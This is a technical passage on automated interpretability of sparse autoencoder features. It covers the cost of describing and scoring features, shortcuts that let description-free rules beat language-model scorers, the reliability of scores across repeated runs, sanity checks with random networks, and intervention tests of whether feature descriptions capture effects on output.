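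Saving $335 per million descriptions hardly justifies setting up the software on a rented H100. If setup takes a day of somebody's time, worth perhaps $500, renting pays off only after about 1.5 million descriptions. But scoring the descriptions by detection and fuzzing, on 100 excerpts each, would cost about $24,100 per million features through the service and, by the same rough estimate, $5,700 on the H100. With scoring included, renting pays off after about 27,000 features.

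That comparison is between two ways of running the same model. GPT-6 Luna would write and score a million descriptions for about $4,000, compared with $6,000 for Llama on the H100. DeepSeek V4 Flash would do it for about $1,900 at Doubleword's batch price. V4 Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, so it needs far less calculation than Llama, but it needs much more memory than one H100 has. The cheapest choice at current prices is therefore an open-weight model on another company's processors. Running a model yourself makes more sense if the text is private, you trained the model, or you already own the hardware.

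Describing a million features can take a long time even on hardware that is already paid for. In 2024 EleutherAI ran a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single RTX A6000, a workstation card. Each description took 3.14 seconds, so a million would take 36 days. Scoring five excerpts took 4.29 seconds, so one test with 100 excerpts for each of a million features would take 2.7 years. Processing many requests at once would shorten both times.

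None of these figures include running the subject model to find activating examples. Running a subject model with 9 billion parameters over 10 million tokens would take an H100 about nine minutes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that analyzing SAE features takes roughly ten times as much computation as analyzing neurons, which would bring the cost to around $7. One run covers every feature, so this cost barely matters for a million descriptions, but it matters more for a handful of features or a huge corpus. Methods that skip the corpus and look at a feature's effect on the model's output need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than searching 25,000 short passages, and at least ten million times less than searching all of the Pile.

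### Caching and batching

Every request to an interpreter begins with the same instructions and worked examples. Many services store this shared text and charge much less to reuse it. Fable's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Caching the 397 shared tokens in EleutherAI's prompt would reduce the cost of a million descriptions from $8,900 to $5,800.

Caching saves more on scoring, where 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens for fuzzing are repeated text. With Fable, it would cut the price of fuzzing scores for a million features from about $167,000 to $56,000. Caching also makes it much cheaper to add worked examples. Going from a few examples to 20 in the prompt by Puri and colleagues added about 2,000 tokens. With Fable, those tokens would cost $16,000 per million features at full price and $400 with caching. Some services only cache prompts above a minimum length.

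Descriptions are rarely urgent, so researchers can also save money by accepting slower processing. DigitalOcean offers up to 50% off batch requests to OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the discount on some models, including Luna, is 30% for requests that can take up to two hours and 40% for those that can take up to eight. These discounts are safer than using a shorter prompt or a weaker model because they don't change the interpreter's input or output.

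### Filtering and routing

Some features can be described without an interpreter. EleutherAI looked for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It started with those that had at most 20 different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. To check that context didn't matter, it put each of these tokens into sentences made of 19 random tokens and measured how often the feature was still active. A substantial share of the features in GPT-2's early layers passed. Software can describe these features by listing their tokens, which is cheaper and more precise than a paraphrase.

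Other filters save less because they remove few features. EleutherAI found that features responding to a token's position in the text made up less than 0.1% of any layer, and only a handful of features in its sample responded to whatever followed a specific token.

Routing extends this idea by sending the interpreter different evidence for different kinds of features. A small embedding model can compare a feature's examples at almost no cost. If the active tokens alone are very similar, the interpreter may need only those tokens. If only the surrounding text is similar, the interpreter gets full excerpts. Input accounts for most of the cost, so replacing 40 excerpts with 40 words would save most of the money.

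The router may discard evidence that the interpreter needs. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a simple router would send the interpreter only the word "stop", so the description would be too broad. A safer router would first check whether the token also activates the feature in scrambled text, as EleutherAI did.

### Saving expensive models for the features that matter

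Most projects need good descriptions of only a few features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* studies units of cross-layer transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, and tries to find the ones that shape the model's response to a given prompt. An average prompt produced 4,188 feature activations in Llama 3.2 1B and 5,190 in Gemma 2 2B. At $0.0235 each, describing all of them would cost $98 for Llama and $122 for Gemma, although this counts a feature again each time it recurs. The method ranks the features by their estimated effect and describes at most 100, for no more than $2.35. The ranking method made a clear difference up to 100 features, but other methods caught up as the number grew.

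Selection also makes agents affordable. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports that its agent makes 13 calls and uses about 17,000 tokens per feature, which costs 34 times as much as a single description. That is $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, or $6,000 per million, and almost $0.13 per feature with the most expensive models it considers. Running Parkhamchuk and Payne's more expensive agent on a million features would cost $390,000 or more.

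When nobody knows in advance which features matter, a cheap first pass can help find the descriptions that need more work. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to separate bad descriptions from good ones. With Luna as the interpreter and a small embedding model at $0.04 per million tokens, describing and scoring a million features would cost about $270. Sending the worst 5% to Fable would add $445, for a total of about $715, compared with $8,900 for using Fable throughout.

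This only works if the cheap score picks the right features. Embedding scores tend to undervalue descriptions of grammar, so some of the money would go on descriptions that were already good. Some would also go on features that no short description fits.

Scoring only a sample of the features also saves money. A thousand features are often enough to compare two prompts or two interpreters, and testing them with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $4 with Luna or $312 with Fable. A sample can't show whether a particular description is right, so researchers still need to test each feature they intend to rely on.

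## Can a description score well without being right?

Testing a feature's description only helps if the score depends on the description. In October 2026, Chen showed that a simple rule that doesn't use the description can beat language models at a common version of the fuzzing test.

### Answering from the marks alone

Neuronpedia stores past fuzzing runs for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating excerpts and five others, all with some tokens marked. A language model judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen took 1,001 runs for 500 random features and tried two rules on the same excerpts. The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one of those runs.

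| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Answer no if the excerpt has as many marks as the non-activating ones get | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the description | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, using the description | 0.812 |

The average for the language models is 0.838, well below either rule.

Both rules work because of how Neuronpedia's software prepares the excerpts. It cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the middle token has the strongest activation 91.3% of the time. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum, which nearly always includes the middle one. Non-activating excerpts have no activations, so the software marks random positions instead. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed, so it picks the same positions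 in one excerpt after another, and these almost never include the middle.

The number of marks also reveals which excerpts are activating. The software bases the number of marks in non-activating excerpts on how many tokens are active in the activating ones. That count includes weakly active tokens, which are not marked in the activating excerpts. Non-activating excerpts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones.

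There is a limit to how well any rule that uses only the marks can do:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the marks fall in the two groups. It is the largest gap any criterion can produce between the share of activating excerpts it picks out and the share of non-activating ones. Suppose the middle token has a mark in 96% of activating excerpts and 1% of the others, and no other criterion separates the groups better. TV is then 0.95, and the best possible rule that uses only the marks scores 0.975. If the marks follow the same pattern in both groups, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Software could make the patterns match by copying the marks from a random activating excerpt onto each non-activating one. Chen worked out this fix but didn't build a test with it.

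Other pipelines have different versions of the problem. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle-token rule scores 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers just 12 features. The current version of Delphi marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every non-activating excerpt but in only 4.3% of activating ones. A rule that answers yes when that token has no mark scores 0.978.

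Chen also found that Delphi uses the same seed to choose the interpreter's examples and the test excerpts. As a result, ten of the 50 activating test excerpts for each feature were also among the interpreter's examples. A description could score well on those ten just by fitting the examples it was written from.

The middle-token result is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens had marks. Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. If the positions in the non-activating excerpts were random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions, so its score of 0.969 is stronger evidence. Detection shows the excerpts without marks, so neither rule applies to it.

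### Scoring from the order of the excerpts

Simulation scoring also has a shortcut, which is to use the order of the excerpts. In OpenAI's published top-and-random test sets, the neuron's five strongest excerpts come first. Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this shortcut.

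The result is possible because a simulation score rewards both identifying which excerpts are active and identifying which tokens are active within them. Suppose a test has two excerpts of four tokens, with activations (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38, although it doesn't identify which token is active.

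The correlation splits exactly into these two parts:

*r* = *r*₍w₎ × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + *r*₍b₎ × η × η̂

*r*₍w₎ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and *r*₍b₎ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, η² is 1/7 and the first part adds nothing to the rule's score, which is therefore √(1/7), or about 0.38.

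This split can change how a comparison looks. Chen ran the same 400 neurons through Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, beating GPT-4 by 0.037, but only 0.010 of that lead came from predicting tokens within excerpts. The rest came from telling the excerpts apart. The within-excerpt part of the score is the relevant one for judging whether a description identifies the right tokens.

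### Do scorers take the shortcuts?

A shortcut in the data distorts the results only if scorers use it. For the first 50 features, the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer on 16 items per scorer. Eleven were activating excerpts with no mark in the middle, and the three language models that Chen checked accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were non-activating excerpts with a mark in the middle, and all three models rejected every one. So there is no sign that the scorers followed the rule, although 16 items are very few.

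It's less clear whether the number of marks influenced the language models. They did somewhat better on features where counting marks also worked well, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. They may have picked up on the count, or some features may be easier for both methods.

Cropping may raise scores without changing which features score highest. To test this, Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary web text cut at random positions. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features stayed in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some of the drop may be because the web excerpts were longer, at 64 tokens instead of 17.

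These results give no reason to throw out existing rankings, but they can't rule out smaller distortions. The comparison used one scorer and one SAE. When Chen tried the same analysis on artificial rankings, it didn't detect a problem until cropping had a weight of about 0.6 in the scores.

The risk is greater when researchers train a scorer. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On the web text, the version trained with descriptions scored only 0.193. A scorer trained on cropped excerpts can learn where activations usually fall from thousands of examples, whereas a prompted language model has little opportunity to do so. If that scorer selects training data for an interpreter, as in Transluce's method, the interpreter could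 learn from descriptions that scored well for the wrong reason.

### Two controls for every score

Chen recommends reporting two other results next to a score. One is the best result from a rule that ignores the description, on the same excerpts. The other is the scorer's result when it gets a shuffled description, meaning one that belongs to a different feature. These are the average simulation scores on the web text:

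| Prediction method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Always predict the same position, for all features | 0.015 |
| Predict the best position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |

Both models clearly use the descriptions, since their scores fall almost to zero when they are given the wrong ones. Llama's lead over the last row is too small to be sure of, but the method in that row has the unfair advantage of access to the answers.

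Testing with shuffled descriptions isn't enough on its own. On Neuronpedia's cropped excerpts, Jev's score also fell nearly to zero when the descriptions were shuffled, so it would have passed that test, which shows only that the scorer uses the description. But a simple rule that ignores the description and always predicts the middle token scored about 0.72 on those excerpts, far above Jev's 0.478. Comparing against such a rule shows how much of the score is available without a description.

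Paulo and colleagues used a similar control, with random descriptions as the baseline. This baseline is easy to beat, because a random feature's description is usually about something else. When Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately broadened descriptions, balanced accuracy often did not fall, so a description can score far better than a shuffled one and still be much too broad. Substituting the description of a closely related feature would be a stricter control.

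Errors in the recorded activations can also make a correct description score badly. GPT-2 produces very large values at the first position of any text, so researchers normally put a special beginning-of-text token there. When Chen recomputed the activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts, the typical correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without that token and 0.98 with it.

### Scoring the same feature again

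Even without shortcuts, a score is of little use if it changes every time somebody repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, using SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, a cleaned collection of web pages called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten excerpts from the 100 that activate the feature most.
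- **Interpreter:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score moves when the pipeline changes. If scores differ as much between two runs on the same feature as they do between features, the ICC is 0.5. It is 1 if every feature always gets the same score. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when a feature's own scores vary more than expected. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

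| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Interpreter | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference, except on fuzzing. Changing the corpus or the draw made a large difference on every score. Low values for the corpus are partly legitimate, because a feature may behave differently in computer code than in encyclopedia articles. That doesn't explain the low values for the draw, since all five draws came from the same 100 excerpts.

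One Pythia feature got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The descriptions can't have caused that range, so the text used for scoring probably did. Checking whether two descriptions are worded alike therefore won't show whether their scores are stable.

### How much of this is the test itself?

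Two details suggest that other pipelines may be more stable than these figures imply. One is the pattern in the average simulation scores:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Each average covers well over 100 features, so chance should move it by only 0.02 or 0.03. But the averages differ by up to 0.64, and the draws come in the same order for two unrelated subject models. Purity follows a similar pattern. The draws therefore seem to have differed systematically, perhaps because a shared random seed picked excerpts of the same rank for every feature.

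A shift that raises or lowers every feature's score together reduces the ICC without changing which features score best. Such a shift may explain some of the near-zero values for simulation and purity, but it can't explain everything, because the order of the features also changed.

The tests were also short. Detection used at most ten activating excerpts and ten others per feature, so a single changed answer could move the score by 0.05. On Pythia, that is about the size of the typical difference between features within one draw. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts of each kind, which should give steadier scores, although they didn't report an ICC.

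Averaging several draws should help as well. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over *K* draws is

*K* × ICC / (1 + (*K* − 1) × ICC)

Averaging five draws would raise the ICC from 0.18 to about 0.52 for detection on Pythia, and from 0.35 to 0.73 for fuzzing. It would not make a score with an ICC of zero more reliable.

### The top ten keeps changing

Average detection and fuzzing scores show little of this instability. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. To check whether the same features scored highest each time, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features in one run with the ten best in another. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list, then divided the result by the value expected by chance. A value of 1 means the lists overlap as much as random lists would.

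Between draws, the overlap on detection was 2.1 times chance for Pythia and 1.0 times for Apertus, and neither is reliably above chance. The overlap on simulation was at or slightly below chance for both. Overlap was highest on fuzzing, at 6.2 times chance for Pythia and 4.5 times for Apertus, but with a couple of hundred features to choose from, even six times chance means only two or three shared features out of ten. After a change of wording, by contrast, the two detection lists shared about nine features.

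Changing the interpreter had an intermediate effect. The reported overlaps for Pythia imply that the top-ten lists for Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini shared six features on purity, four on simulation, three on fuzzing and one on detection. The detection result is surprising because detection had the highest ICC for a change of interpreter. With so few excerpts per feature, many features probably had almost the same detection score, so tiny differences determined which ones made the list.

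Both interpreters are closed models, so the study can't show whether switching to an open-weight model would change the scores more. Their average simulation scores differed by 0.01 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and their detection scores by about 0.01. The gaps between Claude and Llama in the study by Paulo and colleagues are no larger, at 0.01, so they need not be due to one model being closed and the other open.

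The same caution applies to comparisons between SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues tested three types of SAE and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type and how much from the four pipeline choices. The type accounted for 15% of the variation in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. If two papers use different corpora or draws, a difference in their scores is weak evidence that one SAE is better.

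### Is fuzzing unreliable?

Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone because its ICCs are low. This advice is hard to reconcile with the study by Paulo and colleagues, where fuzzing scores correlated with human ratings at 0.69.

The two results can't both hold for the same version of fuzzing. If a score's errors are random, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.24, the ICC when Pythia's descriptions were reworded, would limit the correlation with human ratings to about 0.49, and 0.35, the ICC for a new draw, would limit it to 0.59. A correlation of 0.69 would require a reliability of at least 0.48. The comparison is rough because only 81 descriptions were rated, but the version of fuzzing used by Paulo and colleagues was probably more reliable.

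The average scores suggest the same thing. In the newer study, fuzzing averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, while Paulo and colleagues reported medians of around 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a test that also puts the wrong marks inside activating excerpts, the design that EleutherAI had suspected was too hard for the scorer. If the scorer is close to guessing, its scores will be mostly noise, and rewording the description will change them at random.

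So the verdict probably applies more to this harder version than to fuzzing in general. The easier version produces higher scores, but it has the telltale marks. Matching the marks might avoid both problems, though the scorer would still have to be good enough to do the task.

### Checking stability before comparing scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check that researchers can run on their own pipeline. They repeat the evaluation several times while changing only one thing, preferably the random draw, because that is cheap and often causes the most instability. They then calculate two numbers:

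- The ICC should be at least 0.5. If it is lower, the scores of individual features aren't reliable.
- The overlap between the lists of top features should be at least twice what chance would give. If it is lower, another run will probably pick out different features.

In their own results for the draw, no score reached an ICC of 0.5 on either model. Passing both parts is only a minimum requirement, since a stable score can still reward the wrong thing. The middle-token rule, for example, would get almost the same score on every run.

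With a cheap scorer such as GPT-6 Luna, the check would cost about $20 for five rounds of detection and fuzzing on a thousand features.

The reliability of scores is especially important for pipelines that write several descriptions and keep the best one. Chen scored all 105 descriptions that Neuronpedia had for 49 features, usually two per feature, and then split each feature's excerpts in half. For 25% to 31% of the features, the best-scoring description differed between the two halves. With two descriptions, picking at random would produce a different result about 50% of the time, so the score did better than chance, but a pipeline that relied on so few excerpts would often keep the worse description.

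### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

A stable score from a test without shortcuts can still mislead us about the subject model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models couldn't do anything useful with language. They then used Llama 3.1 70B both to describe 100 features from each SAE and to score the descriptions.

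In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the random versions had fuzzing scores close to the trained version's. The gap was larger in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise each time. Scores then fell almost to chance, so fuzzing does not give everything a high score.

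Random networks can have describable features because language is already sparse. Suppose a token's activations are *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the few concepts present and *D* holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, a mixture of the same few concepts in new directions, which an SAE can still separate. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may also make their input look sparser, but they couldn't tell which of the two effects explains their main result.

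Most features in the random networks respond to one word or a few. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where features tend to be more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

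A description of a random network's feature can score well and be correct. If a feature responds to the word "papers", the description "the word 'papers'" is correct whether or not the network has learned anything. The score measures how well the description matches the feature's activity, not whether the feature reflects something the model learned. Averages also mix simple features with complex ones, so reporting the entropy next to the score would show whether a high average comes mainly from features for single words.

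Some descriptions of random features are wrong even about when the features are active. In the strongest examples of one feature, the active token is always "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama, the interpreter, described the feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, probably because it inferred a common meaning from examples that shared only a word.

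### Autoencoders with random parts

Descriptions can also score well when the SAE is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the subject model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each version and scored the descriptions on 50 activating and 50 random excerpts. The average accuracy was 0.90 for a normal SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points.

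The restricted SAE could still learn a lot, so this result doesn't show that training hardly matters. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could therefore have a random component of 0.8 and a perpendicular learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is about 30 times larger. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was unrestricted.

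A description is about when a feature is active, so a random encoder is the more relevant control. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values and let the SAE learn only its thresholds and decoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is a lot for random directions, so a few impressive examples prove little. But the normal SAE did much better, with an average of 0.90, so the score does distinguish learned activation patterns from random ones, at least on average.

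An interpreter could also describe every unit of an SAE accurately and still miss most of the concepts in the model, because the SAE itself may not have found them. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, each type explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth found 43%. On a real model, nobody has the list of true directions to check against.

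These controls show the same weakness with open-weight and closed models. Heap and colleagues used Llama, Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and both found high scores that overstated how much had been learned. A better interpreter might have recognized "Stark", but it would probably have raised the random network's scores even further.

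## Does a description say what the feature does to the model's output?

A description can pass all of these checks and still give no information about how the feature affects the model's output. Suppose two neurons are active only on numbers, but the later layers give one of them a weight of zero. The description "numbers" would get a perfect score for both, even though switching off the neuron with zero weight would not change the output.

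To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's value while the model is running and compare the outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, separates three claims: that a feature predicts whether a text is positive, that raising its value makes the model write more positive text, and that the model relies on it when judging whether a text is positive. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

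### Swapping a neuron's value

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL against both the neurons' activity and their effects. They counted about 1,700 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8, somewhat more than OpenAI had reported, and picked 300 of these at random.

In the test of activity, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote a sentence containing each one. It also judged whether the description covered other text that activated the neuron. On average, 64% of the fitting phrases activated the neuron, and the description covered 50% of the activating text. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

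It was sometimes hard to tell what a description covered. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and a description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether lasagna is included.

The test of effects used tasks that the model could do perfectly. For example, it should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. In a procedure called an interchange intervention, the researchers recorded a neuron's value on the second prompt, then ran the first prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

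Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had this effect, so they also swapped groups. They chose four common concepts (numbers, verbs, times and locations) that cover 27% of OpenAI's descriptions, and used tasks such as converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well their GPT-4 descriptions matched the concept, then swapped groups ranging from the top 1% to all of the neurons.

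Editing neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the model's answers about as often as editing neurons chosen at random. The descriptions beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than simply picking the neurons whose activations best matched the concept in the test prompts.

The alternative had an advantage because it used activations from the test itself, but the comparison does show that the descriptions left out information that could have been found. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping all of them. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, so a description of any one of them could explain only a small part of the model's behavior.

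### Amplifying a feature

With SAE features, researchers more often use steering, which means raising a feature's value while the model writes and looking for a change in the text. Paulo and colleagues turned this into an intervention score. The subject model continues each prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified, and a scorer then measures how likely the description is after each text:

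*S* = average of [log *p*(description | steered text) − log *p*(description | normal text)]

Suppose the description is "fruits and vegetables", and its log-probability is −6 after the steered text and −9 after the normal text. The difference is 3, so the description is about 20 times more likely after the steered text (*e*³ ≈ 20). This method reverses surprisal scoring, which measures how likely a text is given the description.

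A strong enough intervention would make almost any feature look easy to describe. If amplifying a feature far beyond its normal range makes the model write "the the the" after every prompt, then "the word 'the'" is an excellent description of the result, but says little about the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention:

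*D*₍KL₎(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*t*) × log( *P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*) )

*P*(*t*) is the probability that the next token is *t* without steering, and *Q*(*t*) is the probability with steering. The divergence is 0 if steering doesn't change the probabilities. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. For each feature, the software searches for the amount of amplification that brings the average divergence close to a chosen target.

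The interpreter for this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, received ten prompts with the tokens whose probability rose most under steering, instead of the usual activating excerpts, and summarized what the feature promotes. The scorer then tested the summary on 30 other prompts, each continued by up to eight tokens. The summaries scored higher than those for features of a random SAE and those shuffled between features. Scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output.

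One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its inputs have no such simple pattern, and its activation-based description scored only 0.6 on detection. The feature tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next. Describing its inputs therefore requires working out everything that leads the model to expect such a word, while describing its output only requires reading a list of words.

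Across features in that layer, intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two descriptions, and each score tested a different one. The correlation therefore suggests that features with easily described inputs tend not to be the ones with easily described outputs, not that a good activation-based description tends to be wrong about effects. The correlation was weak or absent in some other layers.

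### Low faithfulness scores

Puri and colleagues included a causal measure in FADE, alongside its three measures of activity. For this measure, faithfulness, the subject model continues random texts with the feature set to several different strengths, and an evaluating model judges whether each continuation contains the described concept. Then

faithfulness = max(*R*₍best₎ − *R*₀, 0) / (1 − *R*₀)

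where *R*₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and *R*₍best₎ is the highest share at any strength. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the feature off and 20% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18.

That is close to the average of about 0.17 for SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. Neurons in the same model averaged about 0.01, and no more than 0.025 in any of the four layers tested. Because the formula uses the best of several strengths, a feature with no effect can score slightly above zero by chance, so 0.01 is barely distinguishable from no effect.

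The gap between SAE features and neurons may partly come from how Puri and colleagues changed the activations. They multiplied a neuron's existing activation by various factors, but because SAE features are usually inactive, they set those to multiples of the feature's highest activation in the dataset. If the highest activation were 8 for both, and the neuron's activation on an ordinary token were 0.1, a factor of 10 would raise the neuron to 1 and the SAE feature to 80. A fairer comparison would hold the KL divergence fixed, as Paulo and colleagues did.

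### Is the description, the feature or the test at fault?

The descriptions are at least part of the problem. In its final step, a language model multiplies its activations by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Multiplying a feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes directly. When Puri and colleagues used these tokens as the description, faithfulness was 0.29, compared with 0.21 for descriptions written from activating text. Both results used the same kind of features and the same test, so much of the improvement probably came from the descriptions. But the token-based descriptions scored much worse on clarity (0.38 against 0.57).

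Even 0.29 is low, and some features may not be suited to producing their concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mostly track what the model has read, from output features, which influence what it writes. They scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models on both roles. The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

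Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in roughly the last third showed the reverse pattern. Features in between often scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, so an interpreter that reads only activating text may often describe what activates a feature when its effect on the output matters more for steering.

Filtering out features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times is larger because it uses AxBench's original results as the baseline, and these were lower than the paper's own unfiltered results.

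One example shows that a correct description can also score poorly because of the test itself. A feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". The description "the word 'primary'" is correct, and the effect makes sense given that description. FADE would give the feature a low score, though, because the continuation contains "school" and hardly ever "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

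A feature may also do the same job in every context without promoting the same words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature's effect can be coherent even if the effect has no single direction in the logits. For example, a feature that helped a model repeat a name from earlier in the prompt would promote "Maria" in one text and "Ahmed" in another. A test that looked for one recurring concept would miss this function.

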